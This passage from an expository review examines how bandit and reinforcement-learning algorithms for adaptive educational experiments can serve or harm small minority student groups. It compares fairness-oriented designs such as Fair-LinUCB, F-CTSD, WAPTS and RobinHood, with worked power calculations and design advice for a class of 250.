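Some studies do report results by group, but for *reinforcement learning* algorithms rather than bandits. Reinforcement learning algorithms choose a series of actions for the same student and account for how each action affects later ones, whereas a bandit treats every choice separately.

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2024) used a reinforcement learning algorithm to teach children in grades 3 to 5 about volume. The lesson was part of a story, and an AI guide replied to the children's messages. The algorithm learned when the guide should give a direct hint, ask a guiding question, offer encouragement or send a smiley. The children in the control condition did the same math without the story or the guide.

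On an eight-point test, the 258 children with the guide improved by 0.84 points and the 68 in the control condition by 0.44, which was not a significant difference. The smallest group with the guide, 41 children who had scored between 0 and 2 at the start, improved by 2.02 points on average. In a second study with a fixed version of the learned policy, seven such children improved by 2.29 points. Their advantage over the five low scorers in the control condition was significant before Ruan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but not after.

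A small group appeared to gain the most, but this doesn't show that the algorithm's choices were responsible. The children with the guide also had a story and hints, and they spent about four times as long on the task. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the result, because low and high scorers spent a similar amount of extra time. Still, only a comparison with a guide that chose its replies at random could isolate the effect of the learned policy.

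The algorithm also hadn't converged on a policy by the end of the first study. It updated after every ten children, and the children's starting scores varied considerably between batches. This is a real example of the problems that a changing mix of students can cause.

Nie, Reuel and Brunskill (2023) used data from 270 participants in the same tutoring system to examine children with different starting scores and levels of math anxiety. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* reports their estimate that a policy using these characteristics would have similar effects to one that ignored them. If so, the low scorers may have benefited from having a guide at all, rather than from personalized replies.

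A newer, larger trial tested a different kind of adaptation. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Python at ten high schools in Taipei for five months in 2025. All students had the same AI chatbot, but half got practice problems in a fixed order and half got problems whose difficulty an algorithm adjusted to their progress. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adjusted order raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The algorithm planned each student's practice from an estimate of her own knowledge and did not compare conditions to find which worked better, so the trial doesn't show how a bandit divides good and bad assignments between groups.

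### Has a live experiment measured harm to a minority?

None of these live experiments measured whether a bandit gave a minority group worse assignments than it would otherwise have received. The evidence for that harm comes from theory, simulations and resampled data. The live experiments could have missed the harm, because they were not designed to find it and most were too small.

In a programming course, Musabirov and colleagues tested a prompt asking students to explain their answers. They ran a bandit alongside uniform assignment, which is the right comparison, but did not report results by group. The bandit gave the prompt to 83% of its students, compared with 49% under uniform assignment. If 10% of the students had done 20 percentage points better without the prompt, that minority's success rate would have been about 7 points lower under the bandit.

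There would have been about 44 minority students under the bandit and 48 under uniform assignment, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups' success rates would have been about 10 percentage points, too large to detect the harm reliably. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 870 minority students under each method, or more than 17,000 students in all.

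Researchers need fewer students if they use the assignment records. They already know how many members of the group received each condition, so they only need to find out which condition is better for the group and by how much. For a gap of 20 points, this again requires about 190 minority students under uniform assignment. If the minority is 10% of the class and the bandit assigns half the class, the total is 3,800 students, about four times as many as took part in the programming course.

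A large platform could collect enough responses from a minority group. The CK-12 question about membrane proteins alone drew 4,674 responses under random assignment. A 10% minority would have supplied about 187 of the responses for any two of the five options, almost exactly the number required. However, the data did not record which students belonged to the group.

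## Designs meant to protect a small group

Researchers have proposed bandit algorithms meant to protect minority groups, though nobody has yet measured in a live course how badly a bandit can serve a minority. PF-UCB, the bargaining algorithm of Baek and Farias, divides the burden of exploration between groups. Other designs try to equalize the groups' rewards, limit how far their assignment probabilities can differ, or make sure the experiment collects enough evidence about each group. Some of these designs can leave a small group worse off than an ordinary bandit would.

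### Equal rewards

Fair-LinUCB, from Huang and colleagues, tries to give two groups the same mean reward. It adds a fairness term to LinUCB's usual score, the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm keeps track of which group is ahead so far and of how each option has done in each group. For option *a*,

*F*(*a*) = mean reward of *a* in the group that is behind − mean reward of *a* in the group that is ahead.

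The fairness term is then (*w*/2) × (*F*(*a*) + 1) × *γ*, where *w* is the smallest uncertainty bonus among the options and *γ* is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose boys are ahead. One video has averaged 0.8 for boys and 0.6 for girls, and another has averaged 0.6 for boys and 0.7 for girls. With *w* = 0.1 and *γ* = 3, the terms are 0.12 and 0.165, so the second video gets 0.045 more than the first. The effect fades as results accumulate, because *w* shrinks.

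The term is the same for every student, regardless of group. If a boy arrives while boys are ahead, the algorithm also steers him toward videos on which girls have done relatively well. It can therefore close the difference by making boys do worse.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated students. They combined the characteristics of 5,000 adults from a public dataset with data on 100 YouTube videos, and used 3,000 of the adults for training and 2,000 for testing. The reward was 0.3 times the video's rating plus 0.4 times the student's education level, plus 0.3 if the speaker had the same gender as the student. Here are the mean rewards in the test, with *γ* = 3:

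| Male and female speakers | LinUCB, men | LinUCB, women | Fair-LinUCB, men | Fair-LinUCB, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.783 |

In the first row, men gained about as much as women lost. In the second, the algorithm removed a difference of 0.012 between the men's and women's mean rewards by lowering the men's by 0.115 and the women's by 0.103. Philosophers call this *leveling down*. It also happened in the third row and in two further tests, where the algorithm trained on all the women first or all the men first.

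Huang and colleagues point out that another value of *γ* might have done better in the second and third rows. In the first row, *γ* = 2 reduced the difference to 0.004 and brought the average reward closer to the best possible, while *γ* = 4 reduced the average reward considerably. But a designer has to choose *γ* before the course begins, and Huang and colleagues leave a method for choosing it to future work.

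The test of Fair-LinUCB had equal numbers of men and women, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would treat a small group. In a class with 25 minority and 225 majority students, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so Fair-LinUCB would often adjust for a difference due to chance.

Equalizing rewards between groups can also conflict with giving everyone the better hint. Suppose hint A works for 60% of the majority and 80% of the minority, while hint B works for 40% of both. The fairness term would favor B because only B gives the groups equal results, even though A works better for both groups.

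A designer can avoid severe leveling down by deciding beforehand how much equality is worth. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, illustrate this with free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California. A program that bought the most court appearances per dollar would favor people who live near the courthouse. With a budget of $80,000, it would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. Their method subtracts a penalty for such differences from the program's benefits and looks for the policy with the highest total:

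value = average benefit − Σ *λ*(*g*) × | spending per person in *g* − spending per person overall |, summed over the groups.

Policymakers set the weights *λ*. We can apply the same idea to the videos by subtracting *λ* times the difference between men's and women's rewards from the average reward. Moving from 0.824 and 0.812 to 0.709 for both groups would then be worthwhile only if *λ* were above 9, meaning that policymakers would give up nine points of everyone's reward to close a one-point difference.

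### Deleting group membership from the data

Huang and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, deleting gender from the data along with every student characteristic clearly correlated with it, such as marital status, clerical work and a low salary. The difference between men's and women's mean rewards was 0.035, compared with 0.037 for ordinary LinUCB.

Their list of deleted features does not include the one that recorded whether the student and the speaker had the same gender. The algorithm may therefore still have had some information about gender, which would make this a weak test of deletion. But research on criminal risk assessments also gives reason to doubt the remedy. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, assessments that ignore gender overestimate how likely women are to reoffend, so courts that rely on them may detain more women.

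In a course, removing group membership and everything correlated with it from the algorithm's inputs produces something close to a non-contextual bandit, which serves a small group well only if that group needs the same hint as everyone else.

### Limits on assignment probabilities

The design in *Fair Adaptive Experiments* combines the welfare constraint, which guarantees at least even odds of a helpful treatment, with envy-freeness and a limit that keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. Within these limits, Wei and colleagues maximize the precision of the experiment's estimate, not the students' rewards. They minimize

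Σ *p*(*g*) × ( *σ*₁²(*g*)/*e*(*g*) + *σ*₀²(*g*)/(1 − *e*(*g*)) ), summed over the groups,

where *p*(*g*) is the group's share of students, *e*(*g*) is its chance of getting the treatment, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₀² are the variances of its outcomes with and without the treatment. The experiment assigns the first batch of students evenly. Before each later batch, it estimates the effects and variances from the results so far and solves the problem again.

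Without the constraints, the solution is *Neyman allocation*, which sends more students to the condition with noisier outcomes. That can work against a group with a high baseline, as this calculation for success-or-failure outcomes shows:

| Success rates | Chance of the better condition, precision only | With the welfare constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 62% | 62% |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
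| 85% and 95% | 38% | 50% |

The welfare constraint changes the result only in the last row, where it raises the chance of getting the better condition from 38% to 50%. In the middle row, the design is the same as uniform assignment. A group is therefore unlikely to do worse than under uniform assignment, but it gets little of the benefit that makes teachers want a bandit.

The guarantee applies in the long run, when the experiment has had many batches and has good estimates for every group. Estimates for a small group are poor for most of a course. Suppose ten minority students have been split evenly between conditions with success rates of 40% and 60%. The better condition will look worse in 17% of courses, and the two will look equally good in another 20%. In the first case, the constraint would protect the group's access to the worse condition, and in the second, it would protect access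 to neither. The harm is limited because the design seldom moves far from an even split.

Wei and colleagues also assume that outcomes arrive without delay and that their distribution stays the same over time. A course where struggling students finish late would violate both assumptions.

### Enough evidence for each group

Another way to protect a small group is to keep the experiment going until it has found out what works for that group. F-CTSD, from Gan and colleagues, is an algorithm of this kind. It looks for the best treatment for each subgroup with as few participants as possible, while giving every treatment a minimum share within every subgroup. For each new participant, it takes these steps:

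1. Estimate the mean reward of each treatment in the participant's subgroup.
2. Calculate which split between treatments would identify the best one fastest, subject to the minimum shares.
3. Assign a treatment at random according to that split.
4. Stop if the evidence from all subgroups together is strong enough, and recommend the treatment with the highest average in each.

The minimum shares can make the experiment longer. Gan and colleagues prove that the required number of participants grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*, where *q* is the smallest minimum share. With a minimum of 10%, the experiment could in theory take up to ten times as long. With two conditions, the increase is usually close to zero, because a nearly even split is already the fastest way to compare them. That split also means that about half the students get the worse condition, and the benefit goes mainly to later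 students.

Gan and colleagues compared F-CTSD with three other algorithms, with a minimum share of 1%. One set of tests used simulated data with 10 treatments and 10 subgroups. The other used records of COVID-19 clinical trials, with 11 treatments and 29 subgroups, and counted a trial as a success if it had posted its results.

| Algorithm | Average shortfall, simulated | Sample size, simulated | Average shortfall, trial records | Sample size, trial records |
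|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum shares | 0.0081 | 115 | 0.0124 | 257 |
| Minimum shares for the whole population only | 0.0083 | 34 | 0.0118 | 102 |
| Nearly uniform assignment | 0.0047 | 179 | 0.0079 | 342 |
| F-CTSD | 0.0048 | 170 | 0.0082 | 301 |

The shortfall is the largest amount by which any treatment missed its minimum share in any subgroup. F-CTSD kept it about as low as nearly uniform assignment did, with 5% to 12% fewer samples. The second row shows that minimum shares for the population as a whole do not protect subgroups. The sample sizes are puzzling because 11 treatments and 29 subgroups make 319 combinations, so 301 samples would be fewer than one for each. The comparison between algorithms is probably more informative than the absolute numbers.

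The algorithm's main weakness for a small group is that its target for errors weights each group by size. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more accuracy for larger groups.

Meeting the same target for the minority alone would take far more students. Suppose an experiment assigns students evenly, the gap is 0.2 in both groups, and the minority makes up 10% of students. After about 100 students, the error probability is 2.6% for the majority and 26% for the minority. The weighted average is 5%, which meets the target. Reducing the minority's error probability to 5% would take about 650 students in total. A designer who wants to protect the minority should therefore set a separate error limit for each group.

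F-CTSD's stopping rule is much stricter than its target because it has to remain valid however often the algorithm checks the evidence. In the same example, the rule as published would continue the experiment for about 31,000 students. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the minority, so the experiment would continue mainly to collect more data from minority students. This protects them well, but it requires more than a hundred classes of 250 students.

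### Minimum exploration rates

A designer can also add a minimum share to an ordinary bandit. In a contextual bandit, the minimum is meant to prevent unlucky early results from stopping a whole group from being assigned to a condition. The next table shows how much a minority of 25 students would lose under different minimums, with a gap of 0.2 between conditions, if everyone else in the group got the better condition. It also gives the standard error of the comparison between conditions for that group and for a group of 100.

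| Minimum share | Students in the worse condition (of 25) | Successes lost | Standard error, 25 students | Standard error, 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 33 points | 17 points |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| 50% (even split) | 12.5 | 2.5 | 20 points | 10 points |

A minimum assignment probability of 10% gives a group of 25 students very little protection. At that minimum, there is a 7% chance that none of them gets the condition the algorithm disfavors. Even splitting the group equally between conditions leaves a standard error as large as the gap.

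The minimum can differ between groups. A minimum of 10% for all 250 students reduces the number of successes by at least five. A minimum of 20% for the minority and 5% for the majority reduces it by 3.25 and produces twice as many results from minority students in the disfavored condition. Gan and colleagues allow separate minimums, although they used a single value in their experiments.

### Choosing which group to sample

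All of these designs accept students in the order they arrive. In *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) ask what researchers can gain by choosing which group the next participant comes from. They measure *simple regret*, the expected loss from following the experiment's final recommendations. This measure excludes losses during the experiment.

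If a group provides a fraction *q*(*g*) of the participants, the worst-case regret for that group falls in proportion to 1/√*q*(*g*). Weighted by each group's share *p*(*g*) of the population, the total is proportional to

Σ *p*(*g*) / √*q*(*g*).

This is smallest when researchers sample each group in proportion to *p*(*g*) to the power of 2/3, where *p*(*g*) is the group's share of the population. A minority that makes up 10% of the population would then make up 19% of the participants, or 47 students instead of 25 in an experiment with 250.

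By this formula, the change reduces the minority's worst-case regret by 27% and raises the majority's by 5%. The weighted total falls by only about 3%, so a researcher who looked only at that total would see little reason to make the change. Sampling the groups equally would reduce the minority's regret by 55% but raise the majority's by 34%. As with F-CTSD, weighting by group size limits how much the optimal design helps a minority.

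Researchers need to control only part of the sample. In this example, they could let 90% of the participants arrive as usual and recruit the other 10% from the minority. If they don't know the groups' shares in advance, they can estimate them from the first participants and recruit selectively later. Shahverdikondori and colleagues tested the estimate-first version on film ratings from 14 groups defined by age and gender, using a standard bandit within each group. It had about 30% less simple regret than ordinary sampling with 15,000 ratings, but was no better with 2,500.

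The method handles each group separately and uses no evidence from the others. It also requires enough minority students. A teacher with 25 of them can't sample 47, but a platform such as ASSISTments might recruit the rest from other courses.

### Dropping weak conditions sooner

WAPTS, from Song and colleagues, addresses a different cause of slow learning, a large number of conditions. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps trying conditions that have done badly, which uses up many students if there are ten of them. WAPTS multiplies each condition's random draw by a factor that depends on its observed success rate *r*:

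score = (1 + *r*) × *r* × draw.

The factor is 1.44 for a condition that has worked for 80% of students and 0.24 for one that has worked for 20%, so the weaker condition would need a draw six times as high as the stronger one's to win.

In Song and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 students and ten conditions, WAPTS raised the share of students who got the best condition from about 35% to 53% with a gap of 0.1, and from about 69% to 82% with a gap of 0.2. They also simulated a class of 239 in which the conditions' success rates were spread over a range of 20 points. Analysts could then confirm the best condition as one of the good ones in 24.8% of runs under WAPTS and 16.5% under Thompson sampling. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite ranking for larger effects, which doesn't match its own results.)

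WAPTS does not use group membership. Song and colleagues warn that ordinary adaptive systems already neglect materials that might help a particular subgroup, and an algorithm that drops weak conditions sooner is likely to make this worse. Song and colleagues also measure success partly by *lenient regret*, which ignores losses below a chosen tolerance and so can hide a serious loss in a small group. For example, if one explanation works for 60% of all students and another works for 62% of the majority but only 30% of a 10% minority, the two explanations' average success rates differ by just over one point.

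Running WAPTS separately for each group would avoid the averaging, but the algorithm could permanently drop the condition that works better for a minority. A condition with no successes has a factor of zero, so the algorithm drops it for good as soon as another condition has a success. Suppose two conditions work for 5% and 15% of a minority, and five students have tried each. In about 10% of courses, the algorithm will drop the better condition because it has no successes and the other has at least one. Song and colleagues suggest forced exploration or periodic resets to let such a condition recover, which a small group with a low baseline would need most.

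### Sharing evidence between groups

A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between learning about each group separately and pooling everyone. It assumes that the gaps in different groups are similar but not identical, and it moves a small group's estimate toward the others' results. The less data the group has, the further its estimate moves.

Suppose a class of 25 minority and 225 majority students has been split evenly between conditions A and B. The standard error of the gap is about 20 percentage points for the minority and 7 for the majority. Let *s* be the typical difference that the designer expects between the two groups' true gaps. The model gives the minority's own results the weight

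(*s*² + 7²) / (*s*² + 7² + 20²)

and the majority's results the rest. The table shows how often the combined estimate would favor the right condition for the minority. A is better for the majority by 20 points, and the minority has the same gap or the opposite one.

| Expected difference *s* | Weight of the minority's own results | Right if both groups need A | Right if the minority needs B |
|---|---|---|---|
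| 5 points | 15% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 20 points | 53% | 97% | 54% |
| 40 points | 80% | 89% | 78% |
| No sharing | 100% | 84% | 84% |

Strong sharing works very well if the groups need the same condition and very badly if they don't. Even mild sharing (*s* = 40) lowers the model's accuracy by six points when the groups need different conditions, though it raises accuracy by five points when they need the same one.

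In principle, a hierarchical model can estimate *s* from the data. But two groups provide only one difference, and in this class that difference has a standard error of 21 points, so the outcome depends largely on the designer's assumption about *s*. With results from twenty earlier experiments or a dozen groups, the model could rely much less on that assumption.

The contextual Thompson sampling described earlier can do something similar with its general and group weights. If the designer starts the group weights with narrow curves around zero, the algorithm treats the groups alike until there is strong evidence that they differ. Wide curves let it treat them differently from the start.

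### Adding characteristics later

Li and colleagues apply the same idea in stages, advising that the algorithm start with few student characteristics and add more as data accumulate. It ignores group membership at first and uses it only once there are enough results to tell whether it matters. If the minority's needs turn out to be the same as the majority's, this spares minority students the drawbacks of having the algorithm learn about them separately.

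The designer may add group membership too late if they wait for a standard test to show that the groups' gaps differ. In the class of 250, with gaps of 20 points in opposite directions, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, even if the split were equal and every student had finished.

A bandit makes this even harder because, once it has converged on the best condition for the majority, it may never collect the evidence that would trigger the second stage. A staged design therefore needs a long burn-in period or a high minimum share for the minority, and it makes more sense over several courses than within one.

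### Testing a rule before using it

All of the designs so far learn from students while assigning them. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, instead use data from people whose assignments are already over. Their algorithm, RobinHood, accepts almost any definition of unfairness that a designer can write as a quantity that must not be above zero. It then works as follows:

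1. Split the data, with 40% for finding an assignment rule and 60% for testing it.
2. Search the first part for the rule with the highest estimated reward among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence limit for the rule's unfairness.
4. Return the rule if the limit is zero or below. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The probability that RobinHood returns an unfair rule is guaranteed not to exceed a limit that the designer sets, such as 5%. Unlike the long-run guarantees of the other designs, this one can hold for a finite amount of data.

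Letting designers define unfairness also avoids the problem with requiring equal rewards. Metevier and colleagues give the example of a personal finance course for people in Maryland and Mississippi, where average incomes in 2015 were about $76,000 and $41,000. No course could equalize these incomes. A designer could instead limit each group's regret per person by requiring that people in each state end up within $500 of the best income that any version of the course could give them.

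Their tutoring experiment used data from people who learned an invented arithmetic operation: divide the first number by ten, round up, and multiply by the second number, so 16 and 4 give 8. One version of the tutorial explained the operation with computer code and examples, and a second explained it in a confusing way with fewer examples. A third gave men a clear explanation and women a false one. After the tutorial, each person answered ten questions. The data covered 1,178 men and 1,403 women, and the researchers weighted the data to simulate a population with only 20% women.

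An algorithm that looks only at average scores could choose the third version. If men scored 90% and women 10% with it, while both scored 70% with the first version, a class with 20% women would average 74% with the third version and 70% with the first. A requirement that women score at least 60% would exclude the third version. In this experiment and two others, on loans and on criminal reoffending, RobinHood found fair rules that performed competitively with those of other algorithms.

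The weighting reduced the women's influence on the average but not the amount of data about them. A real 20% minority among 2,581 people would have had about 516 members, so the test was easier than it looks. In a single course, RobinHood would rarely return a policy. If the course had 25 minority students, 15 would be in the test part of the data. Under one of the confidence limits that Metevier and colleagues use, the margin of error for the group's success rate would be 32 percentage points, even if all 15 had received the assignments under test. With 1,000 minority students, it would be 5 points. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) adds that the method is hard to scale to large datasets with many characteristics, and that its strict guarantee may severely reduce performance.

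### Choosing a design for a class of 250

In a course with two hints, 225 majority students, 25 minority students, and a gap of 0.2 between the hints in each group, the right design depends mostly on how likely the groups are to need different hints. The table shows the expected number of minority students who get their best hint. If the groups need different hints, the rate is 15% with a non-contextual bandit and 57% with a contextual one, based on Li and colleagues' simulations. If they need the same hint, the assumed rates are 80% and 60%.

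| Probability that the groups need different hints | Non-contextual bandit | Contextual bandit, group membership only | Even split for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 15.1 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

If the teacher has no reason to expect the groups to have different needs, the non-contextual bandit is the best choice for both the minority and the whole class. This is probably the case for most ordinary characteristics, such as earlier scores or response times, since personalized help rarely beat the best single option in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*. The teacher should still record group membership so that someone can check the assumption later.

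At a probability of around 30%, the two bandits do about equally well on average, but the non-contextual one is riskier. It gives about 20 of the 25 students their best hint if the needs are the same, but only about 4 if they differ. A teacher who wants to avoid the worse outcome should have the bandit use group membership, with moderately narrow starting curves for the group weights so that the minority can still benefit from the majority's results.

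If the groups are likely to have different needs but nobody knows which hint suits the minority, the contextual bandit should use wide starting curves and no student characteristics other than group membership. Within the minority, each hint should keep at least a 20% share of assignments, so that a few unlucky early results don't rule out a good hint. Equalizing rewards would not help, since the groups' success rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the hints.

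Sometimes the teacher has a good idea of which hint the minority needs. For example, earlier research might favor a hint with a diagram for students who are still learning English. If the teacher is 80% sure, giving that hint to all 25 students puts an expected 20 of them in their best condition, more than any algorithm could achieve by learning from so few students. But there is a 20% chance that the whole group gets the worse hint, with no data to reveal the mistake.

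An even split for the minority becomes more attractive when the course will run again. The group would have at most half a success fewer per course than with the contextual bandit, and the majority could still have its own bandit. After eight courses, about 200 minority students would have been split evenly between the hints, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The ninth course could then start with the hint that works better for them.
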